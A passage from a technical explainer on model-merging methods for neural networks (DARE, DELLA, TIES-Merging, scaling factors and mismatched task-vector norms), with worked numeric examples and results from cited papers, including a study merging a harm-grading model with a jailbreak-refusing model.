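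| | Random 30% | Largest 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the total absolute change | 30% | 58% |
| Share of the squared norm | 30% | 78% |
| Factor that restores the total | 3.33 | 1.71 |
| Factor that restores the norm | 1.83 | 1.13 |
| Norm after multiplying by 3.33 | 1.83 times the original | 2.95 times the original |

The largest 30% of changes hold about 78% of the squared norm, so multiplying them by 1/√0.78, or about 1.13, restores the norm. Multiplying by 3.33 instead makes the vector nearly three times as long as it was before trimming. In DARE, the enlarged survivors make up for the dropped entries, so a unit's total comes out about right. After a trim, the survivors carry more than half of the total, so multiplying them by 3.33 roughly doubles the effect of the fine-tuning when the changes push in the same direction.

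PaddlePaddle, a deep learning toolkit from the Chinese company Baidu, documents trimming and random dropping as interchangeable steps, each with an optional rescale, so a user can make this mistake by changing one setting. Anyone who turns on rescaling for trimming should check which factor the code applies. Restoring the norm is a mild correction, but the factor 1/(1−p) is appropriate only if the changes to keep were chosen without regard to size.

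The norm can also be restored after the merge. *MAGIC* (2025) attributes part of the performance loss in merged models to changes whose size differs from the parents'. It recalibrates that size without training, either in the weights or in the layers' outputs, and reports an 8% improvement over the best existing methods on Llama 2.

### What exactly has to be random

*A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) analyzes DARE through its effect on the loss instead of the layer outputs. If g is the gradient at a weight, meaning the slope of the loss there, a small edit to that weight changes the loss by about the distance moved times g. Dropping a change δ moves the weight by −δ and contributes −δg to the loss. Rescaling a change that is kept moves the weight by δ × p/(1−p) and contributes δg × p/(1−p). Since a share p of the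 changes is dropped and 1−p is kept, the two contributions cancel, provided that the choice of which changes to drop is independent of δg.

According to this argument, the drop needn't be random. This was tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct by multiplying one group of changes by a number k, instead of dropping it, and the other group by the factor that keeps the total constant. When the groups were random, the model scored between 75.36 and 76.35 on GSM8K across six values of k from 0.5 to 1.5. Grouping the changes by sign gave similar scores, from 74.15 to 76.04. When the changes were grouped by the sign of the product δg, the model scored 0.0 at four values of k, 0.15 at another and 26.76 at the last.

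The last test shows that an edit can be tiny for each weight and still ruin the model if it is coordinated with the gradient across billions of weights. Tang and colleagues call randomness with respect to the product necessary and sufficient. Their own results for k above 1 complicate that claim, since the model also collapsed there even though the slope at the starting point predicts that the edit should lower the loss. Presumably, so many coordinated changes overshoot. The derivation also replaces sums with their averages, so it leaves out the same variance as the first proof and can't explain why dropping 99% of the changes fails when dropping 90% works.

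A negative k reverses the sign of a random part of the changes, and for modest values the model still performed close to the original. In the sign-flip test of Yadav and colleagues, reversing the largest changes destroyed performance. The results differ because Tang and colleagues randomly chose which changes to reverse and enlarged the others to compensate, which preserved the combined effect.

### Random dropping inside a merge

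The tests so far have involved one parent at a time. In a merge, DARE processes each task vector separately, and another method then combines the results. With two parents and p = 0.9, both parents' changes remain at only about 1% of weights, so direct conflicts almost disappear.

However, if the next step adds the task vectors, DARE doesn't change the merged weights on average, because each entry keeps its mean. A single draw gives plain task arithmetic plus noise, so any gain must come from that noise, from interactions between layers or from retuning the other settings. On BERT and RoBERTa, Yu and colleagues measured an average improvement of 0.36% for task arithmetic and 0.84% for TIES-Merging. Their results on merged 13-billion-weight models were uneven. For each small-model merge, they tried nine drop rates and kept the best, which by itself favours merging with DARE because it has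 an extra setting to tune.

When DARE is combined with TIES-Merging, the random drop usually replaces the trim. DARE at p = 0.9 sets about 90% of the entries to zero, so a trim that then keeps the largest half would remove only zeros. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), on Liquid AI's language models, describes a DARE-TIES variant that drops entries at random instead of trimming them, then resolves sign conflicts as TIES-Merging does. Its DARE-linear variant skips the sign step and adds the remaining changes directly.

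Because the drop is random, merging the same parents with the same settings gives different models unless the random seed is also the same. Four runs of DARE on the BERT paraphrase model at p = 0.99 averaged 79.96, with a standard deviation of about 6 points.

### DELLA: letting size set the odds

Deep, Bhardwaj and Poria (2024), in *DELLA-Merging*, proposed a compromise in which every change can survive but large ones have better odds. DELLA ranks the changes that feed each unit by size, giving the largest rank 0, and sets the drop probability of change i to

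pᵢ = (p − ε/2) + ε × rankᵢ/n

where p is the average drop rate, n the number of changes in the row, and ε the spread between the best and the worst odds. It then divides each survivor by its own 1−pᵢ, so the average of every entry stays correct. With ε = 0 this is DARE. If the probabilities are only 0 and 1, it is the trim from TIES-Merging.

With p = 0.6 and ε = 0.4, the largest change in a long row has a 40% chance of being dropped and is multiplied by 1.67 if kept, while the smallest has nearly an 80% chance and is multiplied by nearly 5. The variance relative to a change's squared size is therefore lowest for the largest changes. If the changes are normally distributed, the total variance falls from 1.5 times their squared norm under DARE to about 0.95 times, and the small changes still keep their original values on average.

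DELLA's measured benefit over DARE is modest. Deep and colleagues merged three models of 13 billion weights each, one for instructions, one for mathematics and one for code, in every combination. The later steps of the merge were the same for all methods, and DELLA scored on average 1.2 points higher than DARE and 3.6 points higher than the TIES trim. The paper reports one score per merge, and both DELLA and DARE drop changes at random, so a gap of about a point may not hold with other random seeds. The TIES trim still did better than DELLA at merging the mathematics and code models, averaging 43.4 against 42.4.

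The methods differed most on the merge of the instruction and code models, which solved 9.6% of the MBPP problems with the TIES trim, 35.2% with DELLA and 32.8% with DARE. Deep and colleagues noticed that the trimmed merge answered in the chatty style of the instruction model instead of writing structured code. They attribute the instruction model's dominance to the lack of rescaling.

But rescaling can strengthen one parent's skill in the merged model while weakening another's. In the merge of the mathematics and code models, turning on DELLA's rescaling at λ = 1 raised the GSM8K score from 42.2 to 63.8 and lowered the MBPP score from 25.6 to 19.2. The average of the two scores rose by 7.6 points despite the loss on code.

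## Settling sign conflicts and averaging what is left

After the trim, TIES-Merging picks one direction for each weight and averages only the changes that point that way. Let a₁, …, aₙ be the n parents' changes to one weight, with a zero wherever the trim removed a change. The elected sign is the sign of their sum:

s = sign(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

This is the direction with the larger total magnitude. The merge then takes the mean of the changes that have this sign:

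m = (sum of the changes with sign s) / (number of changes with sign s)

This is the disjoint mean. Zeros and changes in the other direction enter neither the sum nor the count. The last step applies the scaling factor λ:

merged weight = base weight + λ × m

The table finishes the running example with λ = 1. Plain averaging and task arithmetic work on the untrimmed changes.

| Weight | A after trimming | B after trimming | TIES-Merging | Plain average | Task arithmetic, λ = 1 |
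|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4.0 | 0 | +4.0 | +2.25 | +4.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.1 |
| 5 | −3.0 | +3.5 | +3.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 |

On weight 5 the trimmed changes sum to +0.5, so the elected sign is positive, and B's +3.5 is the only change with that sign. The merge discards A's −3.0 and applies B's change in the opposite direction, which leaves the weight 6.5 thousandths from A's trained value. Plain averaging leaves the weight almost at its base value, 3.25 thousandths from each parent's trained value.

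Over all five weights, the plain average is 4.1 thousandths from each parent. The TIES merge is 3.5 thousandths from B and 7.4 from A, so it is farther from A than the untuned base model, which is 5.2 away. The merge may still do A's task better than the average does, because it keeps A's largest change in full.

The rule also switches abruptly between signs. If A's change on weight 5 were −3.6 instead of −3.0, the sum would be −0.1 and the merged change would jump from +3.5 to −3.6, while the plain average would move only from +0.25 to −0.05.

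### How often the parents conflict

The sign election matters only where at least two parents have surviving changes with opposite signs. If the parents' changes are unrelated and each parent keeps 20% of them, two parents both have surviving changes on 4% of weights and conflict on 2%, so nearly all of TIES-Merging's effect comes from the trim and the disjoint mean. With eight parents, about 31% of weights have a conflict.

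Real parent models can conflict less or more than this. *Altair-Nidhogg* (Khan, R and P, 2026) merged four specialist versions of Laya, a 421-million-weight model from Intel that picks one answer from a list of options. At weights where two specialists both had one of their largest changes, the signs differed only about 12% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated changes. Most of that agreement arose because all four task vectors were computed by subtracting the same general fine-tune, so the random noise from that one training run appears in every vector with the same sign.

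Longer separate training tends to raise the conflict rate. *PACT* (2026), which trains several branches of a model for medical diagnosis, measured this rate at successive checkpoints with a density of 50%. The share of surviving positions where at least one branch had the losing sign rose from 19.8% to 38.0%. Over the same period, the cosine similarity between the branches' task vectors (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular) fell from 0.61 to 0.18.

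With three or more parents, the merged sign can also depend on whether the method sums the parents' changes or counts how many parents have each sign. PaddlePaddle offers both and sums by default. If three parents changed a weight by +1.0, +1.0 and −3.0, the sum is −1.0, so the merged change is −3.0. Counting parents instead gives +1.0. Summing therefore favors a parent whose changes are larger throughout.

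### The results of 2023

Yadav and colleagues compared TIES-Merging with task arithmetic on seven language tasks using T5 models and eight image tasks using ViT models. They did this once with recommended settings (λ = 0.4 for task arithmetic; λ = 1 and a density of 20% for TIES-Merging) and once with settings tuned on a validation set (held-out examples with known answers). The scores are average accuracies.

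| Model | Separate parents | Task arithmetic, recommended | TIES-Merging, recommended | Task arithmetic, tuned | TIES-Merging, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 82.8 | 73.2 | 69.7 | 73.2 | 73.9 |
| T5-large | 88.8 | 73.5 | 74.4 | 73.3 | 76.9 |
| ViT-B/32 | 90.5 | 60.4 | 72.4 | 70.1 | 73.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | 94.2 | 83.3 | 86.0 | 84.5 | 86.0 |

TIES-Merging did better than task arithmetic in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was T5-base without a validation set, where it scored 69.7 against 73.2. Tuning raised its score by more than four points and put it slightly ahead, so the recommended settings probably suited it poorly. The largest gap was on ViT-B/32, where TIES-Merging led by 12 points with recommended settings and by 3.5 after tuning, because λ = 0.4 was a poor choice for task arithmetic on that model.

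These results are from 2023 and cover models with fewer than a billion weights. Even the best merges scored 8 to 17 points below the separate parents after tuning.

TIES-Merging's advantage is less consistent on larger language models. In *SimMerge*, Bolton, Aakanksha and colleagues (2026) merged 240 pairs of Cohere models with 7 billion weights each, counting both models equally. Plain averaging was the best method for 96 pairs, spherical interpolation (which follows an arc between the two models instead of a straight line) for 88, and TIES-Merging for 56.

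TIES-Merging's results varied widely by task. Bolton and colleagues merged pairs of models and measured how much of a specialist's advantage over the other model, on the specialist's own task, the merged model recovered. TIES-Merging recovered 83.3% of the advantage in mathematics but −10.2% on multilingual tasks, meaning the merged model did worse there than the model without multilingual training. In three-way merges of models with 111 billion weights, the average loss relative to the specialist was 13.9% for TIES-Merging, 14.5% for plain averaging and 12.4% for spherical interpolation.

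### Which steps do the work

Yadav and colleagues also removed one step at a time when merging T5-base models and (IA)³ adapters. These adapters are the small sets of multipliers from the sign-flip test, here trained on eleven tasks. The scores come from the validation set, so they are higher than the test scores for the same merges.

| Version | T5-base | (IA)³ |
|---|---|---|
| All steps | 74.5 | 70.7 |
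| Without the trim | 73.0 | 70.6 |
| Without the sign election | 73.1 | 69.6 |
| Without the disjoint mean | 72.6 | 67.5 |
| Without scaling (λ = 1) | 72.0 | 65.5 |

Removing the trim lowered the score by 1.5 points on T5-base but only 0.1 on (IA)³. Removing the election lowered it by 1.4 points on T5-base and 1.1 on (IA)³. Without the election, the merge still leaves out zeros but averages positive and negative changes together, so weight 5 in the example would move by +0.25 instead of +3.5.

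The steps that set the size of the merged change mattered more. Without the disjoint mean, the merge divides by the total number of parents, which lowered scores by 1.9 points on T5-base and 3.2 on (IA)³. A larger λ can't fully repair this, because it would also enlarge the changes that every parent shares, which were already the right size. Fixing λ at 1 lowered scores the most, by 2.5 points on T5-base and 5.2 on (IA)³.

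The Laya merges provide a second ablation, with parent models that were much more alike. Khan and colleagues scored each merge by the share of the specialists' gains it kept, from 0% for the general model the specialists started from to 100% for the specialist itself.

| Merge of four specialists | Gains kept | Change in general accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trim to 20%, no election | 31% | +0.5 points |
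| Election, no trim | 59% | +1.9 |
| TIES-Merging, 20%, λ = 1 | 64% | +1.5 |
| TIES-Merging, 20%, λ = 1.5 | 76% | +1.1 |
| Plain average | 52% | +1.7 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 0.5 | 75% | +1.1 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 1 | 42% | −9.0 |

Trimming alone performed worse than a plain average, probably because the merge still divided by four at weights where only one specialist's change had survived. Sign election without trimming performed nearly as well as the full method.

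Task arithmetic at λ = 0.5 kept as much of the gains as the best TIES merge, with the same general accuracy, although TIES-Merging did much better when both used λ = 1. Both of those best settings were chosen on the test questions, so both figures are somewhat inflated. The estimates are also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 50 to 76% around the 64% figure and 38 to 64% around the plain average's 52%. On this model, most of TIES-Merging's benefit came from giving the merged change a more useful size. Training one model on all the specialists' data kept 116 to 120% of the gains, more than any merge.

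### What wrong signs cost

An election can pick the wrong sign, since the larger total is only a guess at which sign serves all the tasks. To measure how much accuracy this loses, Yadav and colleagues trained a single (IA)³ adapter on all eleven tasks together and used the signs of its changes as the elected signs, leaving the rest of the merge unchanged. Accuracy rose from 66.4% to 72.0%, compared with 73.1% for the jointly trained adapter and 71.4% for the separate parents.

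Signs accounted for 5.6 points of the 6.7-point gap to joint training. Taking the signs from the jointly trained model isn't a usable method, because anyone who has that model doesn't need the merge, but the result shows how much information the signs carry.

Part of the gain may come from removing unopposed changes that joint training would not have made, rather than from settling conflicts between parents. In ordinary TIES-Merging, a change that survives in only one parent always has the elected sign. With borrowed signs, it can have the opposite sign and be discarded. If the jointly trained model had moved weight 1 down, the merge would discard A's +4.0 even though B has no surviving change there. As in the sign-flip test, (IA)³ is a favorable case for signs, and it's unclear how much of the 5.6 points would carry over to full fine-tuning.

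There is evidence that sign conflicts aren't what breaks merges of large language models. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 merges from four model families. Seven of the merges collapsed, performing far below the base model, but merges with more sign conflict tended to be less likely to collapse.

A measure based on how widely the parents' changes vary at each weight, multiplied by the merge's scale, worked better than the conflict rate, flagging five of the seven bad merges and none of the fifteen harmless ones. The conflict rate ignores the size of the changes. Two parents may disagree on half the weights by tiny amounts and do no harm, and a few very large changes can ruin the merge even if no other parent opposes them.

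Electing signs can still help a merge that would otherwise perform poorly. Lee and colleagues merged a mathematics model and a coding model, both based on Qwen2.5-7B, and averaged the scores on six general tests. TIES-Merging scored 61.1 and task arithmetic 49.5, while the parents scored 61.5 and 64.8. But on the HumanEval coding test, the TIES merge solved 17.7% of problems, compared with 59.8% for the coding parent. Both methods used one shared scale, so tuning it might improve their results.

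Their own method, PRISM, averages the task vectors first and then shrinks the average toward zero, removing changes that are small compared with the disagreement in that layer. In the running example, with a cutoff of 0.5, it would keep only weight 1, at +1.75, and return the contested weight 5 to its base value instead of giving it to B. PRISM scored 67.8 on the six tests and 51.2% on HumanEval. For this pair, resetting contested weights therefore looks better than giving each one to a single model, but PRISM also shrinks uncontested changes, so the difference in scores may not come only from how it handles conflicts.

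### Setting the scaling factor

With a disjoint mean and λ = 1, a change that survives from only one parent enters the merged model at its trained size. The problem is that the model receives many such changes from different parents at once.

For twelve unrelated parents with normally distributed weight changes, each trimmed to its largest 10%, TIES-Merging produces a merged vector with a norm about 1.8 times a single parent's. A plain average of the same twelve has a norm about 0.29 times a single parent's. At λ = 1, TIES-Merging would therefore move the model roughly six times as far from the base as averaging does. The two would move it equally far at a λ of about 0.16.

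Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, tested the effect of the scaling factor λ on four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion weights. They merged twelve public fine-tuned versions of each model, varied λ from 0.1 to 1.9, and plotted the norm of the merged vector against average accuracy on 16 general benchmarks. With TIES-Merging, the norm rose quickly with λ and accuracy fell steadily at every density they tried. When they averaged the task vectors in task arithmetic, accuracy stayed flat over the same range and dropped only when they raised λ to 10. When they summed the vectors instead, task arithmetic also became sensitive to λ.

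Their explanation is that the changes in unrelated parents mostly cancel when averaged, so λ multiplies something close to zero. TIES-Merging prevents this by trimming the small changes that would pull the mean toward zero and removing those that oppose the elected sign. If the remaining large changes don't combine into a shared skill, a higher λ only moves the model further from the base.

Hitit and colleagues chose λ = 0.1 for TIES-Merging, the lowest value they tested. Accuracy was still rising as λ fell toward 0.1, so the best merge by this measure changed the base model only slightly. At that setting, a lone surviving change of +4.0 moves its weight by 0.4. With all twelve parents, TIES-Merging improved on the base model by an average of 0.13 points, compared with 1.02 points for averaged task arithmetic.

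These results depend on the choice of test. Only a quarter of the individual parents beat their own base model on the 16 benchmarks, so a merge that reproduced the parents faithfully would often have scored below the base too. Khan and colleagues tested the skills the specialists had been trained for, and found that TIES-Merging kept more of the gains as λ increased, with 36% at λ = 0.5, 64% at 1 and 76% at 1.5. A λ chosen on general benchmarks will tend to be too small to preserve the parents' special skills.

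Nor does a value of λ carry over from one program to another, because implementations differ in how they combine the surviving changes. FusionBench's documentation gives a sum as the default instead of a mean, and Hitit and colleagues write the step as a division by the number of all parents. Take four parents, of which either one or all changed a weight by +4.0:

| Last step | One parent changed it | All four changed it |
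|---|---|---|
| Disjoint mean | +4.0 | +4.0 |
| Sum | +4.0 | +16.0 |
| Division by all four | +1.0 | +4.0 |

Setting λ to 0.25 makes the sum equal to dividing by all four, but no single λ makes either one equal to the disjoint mean. In FusionBench's tests on two image models and two language models, average performance peaked near λ = 0.3 and fell below that of the pre-trained model at high values of λ. Using the 2023 recommendation of λ = 1 with FusionBench's default settings therefore produces a much larger merged change than intended.

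Making a task vector too large also does more harm than making it too small. *DisTaC* (2025) scaled single task vectors of the image model ViT-L/14 by a factor λ on eight tasks. Accuracy often stayed the same or rose slightly when λ was below 1, but it fell quickly when λ was above 1. At λ = 3, the model did worse on every task than it had before fine-tuning.

A sensible first step is to divide the norm of the merged vector by that of a typical parent vector, which requires only the weight files. If the ratio is 1.8, λ = 1 will take the model almost twice as far from the base as a typical fine-tuning run did, so the search should start at about 0.5. Testing larger values on held-out examples from each parent's task can then show whether they recover more of the skills.

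## Merging models whose changes differ in size

Comparing the merged vector with a typical parent's task vector makes sense only if the parents' vectors have similar norms, and often they don't. The difference in norms doesn't affect trimming, but it gives the parent with the longer vector more influence in the later steps of a merge.

### Why one vector is longer than another

A task vector's length depends on the learning rate and on the number of training steps, which grows with the amount of data and the number of passes over it (epochs). *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) works out the simplest case, in which fine-tuning takes a single step computed from all the training data at once:

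task vector = −(learning rate) × (gradient of the loss)

Ten times the learning rate then gives a vector ten times as long in exactly the same direction. Real fine-tuning takes thousands of steps on small batches of data. The norm would grow in proportion to the number of steps if they all pointed the same way, and with the square root of that number if they were unrelated.

Lee and colleagues continued training two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, one on Japanese web text and one on biomedical abstracts, and tracked the score they use to predict bad merges. This score is proportional to the norm when the two vectors are unrelated and equally long. It grew roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens, and the merge was still harmless after a billion tokens per model. By extrapolation, the score would have crossed the danger threshold at about 7.5 billion. With a learning rate five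 times as high, it went well past the threshold within one more billion tokens. Both models kept getting better at predicting their own kind of text, but their plain average fell 20.3 points below the base model on six general tests.

The learning rate has a similar effect on image models. *DisTaC* reports that fine-tuning at ten times the usual rate, for the same number of steps, made the task vectors five to seven times as long on all eight tasks. The vectors lengthened by almost the same factor across the layers.

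This problem rarely shows up in standard benchmarks because one group usually fine-tunes all the parents with one recipe. *Task Alignment* (de Jorge, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) found that norms vary much more outside these benchmarks. Among 20 image-classification parents that researchers often use to test merging, the longest task vector has a norm of 2.79. Among four parents of the same network size, fine-tuned for tasks such as estimating depth and reconstructing human bodies in 3D, the shortest has a norm of 12. *Decouple before Integration* (2026) reports that the gap can be even larger, about 30-fold, between a model trained on example answers and one trained by reinforcement learning.

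### The running example with a short vector

Suppose every change in parent A is 30 times smaller than before and B stays the same. The density is again 40% and λ is 1.

| Weight | A ÷ 30 | B | A after trimming | B after trimming | TIES-Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.13 | +0.5 | +0.13 | 0 | +0.13 |
| 2 | −0.01 | +0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | +0.05 | −2.0 | 0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| 4 | +0.01 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
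| 5 | −0.10 | +3.5 | −0.10 | +3.5 | +3.5 |

A's change of +0.13 on weight 1 survives because it is the largest in A's own vector. If we ranked all ten changes together and kept the top four, all four would be B's, and none of A's changes would reach the merge. Trimming each vector separately also protects A's change from B's +0.5 on the same weight, which is trimmed as noise because it is small relative to B's other changes. A plain average would have moved the weight by +0.32, mostly because of B's change, which is nearly four times A's.

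The sign election offers no such protection. The original A narrowly lost weight 5, but now its change would have to be more than 35 times as large to win. A's change to weight 3 did not survive, and B moves that weight 40 times as far in the opposite direction. Over all five weights, the merge is 0.55 thousandths from B and 4.1 thousandths from A. The base model, which has no fine-tuning, is only 0.17 thousandths from A, so the merge is about 24 times as far from A as the base model is.

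### How much influence the longer vector has

*DisTaC* puts the imbalance into a formula for two perpendicular task vectors. Let δ be the norm of the shorter vector divided by the norm of the longer. The squared norm of their sum is then (1 + δ²) times that of the longer vector, and the cosine similarities follow:

cosine of the sum with the longer vector = 1/√(1 + δ²)

cosine of the sum with the shorter vector = δ/√(1 + δ²)

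The last column below shows the share of sign conflicts in which the longer vector has the larger change, assuming unrelated, normally distributed changes and no trimming.

| Ratio of norms | Cosine with longer | Cosine with shorter | Conflicts that go to the longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 70% |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 87% |
| 30 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 98% |

Trimming makes the sign election favor the parent with larger changes even more. If each parent keeps its largest 20% of changes and one task vector is five times as long as the other, the smallest change kept from the longer vector is larger than practically every change in the shorter one, so the shorter one loses nearly every conflict. Real task vectors have more extreme entries than a normal distribution, which reduces this effect somewhat.

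*DisTaC* concludes from the formula that the merged model will behave like the parent with the longer vector, but the sum's direction alone doesn't establish this. The sum still contains all of A's changes at full size, and to a first approximation, the output on one of A's inputs shifts by A's contribution plus B's. A's skill survives if B's contribution on that input is small. A longer B does increase any disturbance to A's inputs. If the disturbance is a tenth of A's own effect at equal norms, it is half of A's effect when B's norm is five times A's, and three times A's effect when B's norm is thirty times A's. The person merging may also have to lower λ to control B, and a shared λ shrinks A's changes too.

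The experiments show losses in accuracy. *DisTaC* merged eight image models after retraining one at ten times the learning rate, repeating this for each of the eight. It also ran a mismatch test on four language tasks. The scores below are the merged model's accuracy as a percentage of the separate parents' accuracy. WUDI-Merging is a newer method that needs only the weight files. The last column gives the scores after *DisTaC*'s own repair of the long vector.

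| Merge | Similar norms | Mismatched norms | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, task arithmetic | 78.0 | 71.8 | 78.2 |
| ViT-B/32, TIES-Merging | 82.0 | 66.4 | 81.0 |
| ViT-B/32, WUDI-Merging | 93.9 | 52.6 | 93.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, task arithmetic | 91.7 | 64.7 | 91.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, TIES-Merging | 80.7 | 47.7 | 51.6 |

*DisTaC* reports a loss of up to 14% from one long vector, but its detailed results include larger drops, such as 15.6 points for TIES-Merging and 41.3 for WUDI-Merging on the small image model. On that model, TIES-Merging went from four points ahead of task arithmetic to five points behind it.

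De Jorge and colleagues saw a similar reversal without trying to produce one. When they merged image classification models, whose vectors were short and similar in norm, TIES-Merging averaged 74.9% accuracy and task arithmetic 72.7%. When they merged four models that label laser scans, whose norms differed widely, TIES-Merging kept 88% of the parents' performance and task arithmetic 97%. The two groups of models also differ in their tasks, so the comparison only suggests that the difference in norms caused the reversal.

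### A grading model and a refusing model

Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, tried to combine two safety skills in Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small instruction-following model from Google. They fine-tuned one copy on the CARES dataset to grade how harmful a medical prompt is, from 0 to 3. They fine-tuned another to refuse jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. Both runs used the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs, but the grader had about 9,000 examples and the refuser 262,000, so the refuser took about 29 times as many steps.

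The refuser's changes had norms four to five times as large as the grader's in every layer, ranging from 0.84 to 1.41 per layer against 0.20 to 0.35. This is close to the ratio that unrelated steps would produce, which is the square root of 29, or 5.4. The two vectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so the parents' changes didn't oppose each other overall.

Choudhary and colleagues merged the two with mergekit, giving them equal weights. They then repeated the merges with a refuser trained on only 9,000 examples. All scores are percentages.

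| Model | Graded correctly | Jailbreaks refused | Graded correctly, 9,000-example refuser | Jailbreaks refused, 9,000-example refuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3 | 28.7 | 0.3 | 28.7 |
| Grader | 77.0 | 0.8 | 77.0 | 0.8 |
| Refuser | 0.8 | 88.0 | 0.4 | 77.0 |
| Linear average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 10.5 | 58.8 |
| TIES-Merging | 0.6 | 82.2 | 0.4 | 69.2 |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 20.0 | 29.2 |

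With the full-data refuser, every merge kept most of the refusal skill and lost most or all of the grading skill. The TIES merge was almost a copy of the refuser. It answered 74.3% of harmless requests, compared with 73.8% for the refuser and 92.9% for the base model. Spherical interpolation gave nearly the same results as linear averaging because mergekit switches to the linear formula when the weights being combined point in almost the same direction.

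Choudhary and colleagues attribute the collapse to the refuser's larger changes. The refuser's change was larger in 73.5% of sign conflicts. If the changes were normally distributed, a norm ratio between four and five would put this figure at about 84 to 87%, so part of the refuser's extra norm probably comes from a minority of very large changes. But the election can't be the whole explanation, because the grader's change was larger in about a quarter of the conflicts, and linear averaging, which has no election, also lost most of the grading skill.

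The base model graded correctly only 0.3% of the time, while guessing among the four grades would get about a quarter right, so it was probably not giving usable grades at all. The merged models may not have been either, because the refuser learned to answer harmful prompts with a refusal, the grader learned to answer them with a grade, and one reply can't easily do both. A merged model might still distinguish levels of harm internally but respond with a refusal.

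### Testing the size explanation

Training the refuser on as little data as the grader did not preserve grading in the linear average or the TIES merge, which scored 10.5% and 0.4%. This suggests that the size gap was not the only cause of the collapse. The shorter training did reduce refusal in the linear average from 81.1% to 58.8%, so the size of the refuser's changes affects how strongly the merged model refuses.

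DARE-TIES raised grading accuracy to 20.0%, but this was only about a quarter of the grader's accuracy, and the merge lost nearly all the effect of the refusal training. It refused 29.2% of jailbreaks and answered 92.4% of harmless requests, almost the same as the base model's 28.7% and 92.9%.

Choudhary and colleagues treat the rerun as evidence that size causes the collapse, with the caveat that the new refuser was also weaker on its own, scoring 77.0% instead of 88.0%. They report that the share of changes larger than 0.002 fell from 0.10% to 0.002%, but they give no layer norms for the new refuser, so it isn't clear how closely the two vectors matched. They did not try shrinking the full-data refuser's vector to the grader's norm before merging, which would separate the effect of size from everything else, and leave that to future work. Size contributes to the collapse, but these experiments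 don't show that it is the only cause.

Linear averaging halves the grader's vector, so it would also help to test how well the base model grades with only half of that vector added. This test takes little compute, but nobody has reported it. If grading already fails in that test, the refuser didn't cause the loss.

Choudhary and colleagues identified which attention heads (units that pass information between positions in the text) each model needs. The merged models kept 49 to 65% of the heads that the grader needs, but none graded more than 12.9% of prompts correctly, so counting the surviving heads wouldn't have revealed how poorly they grade.

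### Matching the norms before merging

The obvious remedy is to rescale the vectors to the same norm. De Jorge and colleagues tested this on their four varied vision tasks, separately for each layer. For parent t in layer l, the factor is

factor = (smallest norm of any parent in layer l) / (norm of parent t in layer l)

so the shortest vector keeps its size and the others shrink to match it. They describe the next step as averaging, although their formula adds the rescaled vectors without dividing by the number of parents.

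Rescaling barely helped. The merged model kept 87.8% of the parents' performance, compared with 87.7% for plain averaging and 88.6% for task arithmetic with a tuned λ. Rescaling each whole vector by a single factor did slightly worse. The same group had found that merges worked best for the two tasks whose vectors had the smallest and most similar norms, and got worse when the body-reconstruction task, which has a much longer vector, was added. The failure of rescaling suggests that the vector's length wasn't the only difficulty. Body reconstruction is also a very different task from the other two.

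Matching norms can't help when all the vectors are too long. When Lee and colleagues merged a mathematics model and a coding model, they rescaled both parents' vectors to the smaller norm, but the plain average still scored 18.5 points below the base model's 68.0 on the general tests. Shrinking the averaged vector to 2.2% of its length brought the score back to 68.1, but mostly by returning the model to the base. The shrunken merge solved 62.2% of HumanEval problems, about the same as the base model's 62.8%.

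Shrinking a vector also removes some of its parent's skill. A vector that is five to seven times too long has to be multiplied by about 0.14 to 0.2, which leaves that parent close to the base model. In *DisTaC*'s tests, rescaling alone recovered only a small part of the accuracy lost to the mismatch.

*DisTaC* therefore adds a short round of training. It shrinks the long vector to the mean norm of the others and adds it to the base model. It then trains the result to reproduce the original parent's output probabilities on unlabeled inputs from that parent's task, a technique called distillation. A penalty on the distance from the starting point keeps the vector short. After 500 steps, the norm was about 1.1 times its target, and the parent had regained its accuracy. So a much shorter vector was enough for that accuracy, although rescaling alone didn't produce one.

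After this repair, the image merges scored within about a point of what they had scored when the models' changes had similar norms. Llama 2 recovered just as well under task arithmetic but hardly at all under TIES-Merging, which scored 51.6%, compared with 80.7% when the norms were similar. All the tests were classification tasks, so they don't show whether a repaired model still writes good code or long answers.

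Similar norms don't guarantee a good merge either. *DisTaC* also trained parents with label smoothing, which makes a classifier less certain of its answers. With these parents, TIES-Merging on the small image model kept only 62.0% of the parents' accuracy, worse than with mismatched norms.

### Correcting the size after merging

The weight-based version of *MAGIC*'s recalibration uses the parents' task vectors to compute a scaling factor for each layer of the merged vector. For a plain average of eight perpendicular task vectors, the factor is √8, or about 2.8. If the task vectors are equally long, this restores the norm lost in averaging. A second version compares the outputs of the merged model's layers with those of the parents, using one unlabeled example per task.

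Some layers are very sensitive to being enlarged, so *MAGIC* only shrinks the ten most sensitive layers and only enlarges the others. It finds the sensitive layers with a general image dataset, so even the weight-based version uses some data, although the method still works well without this step.

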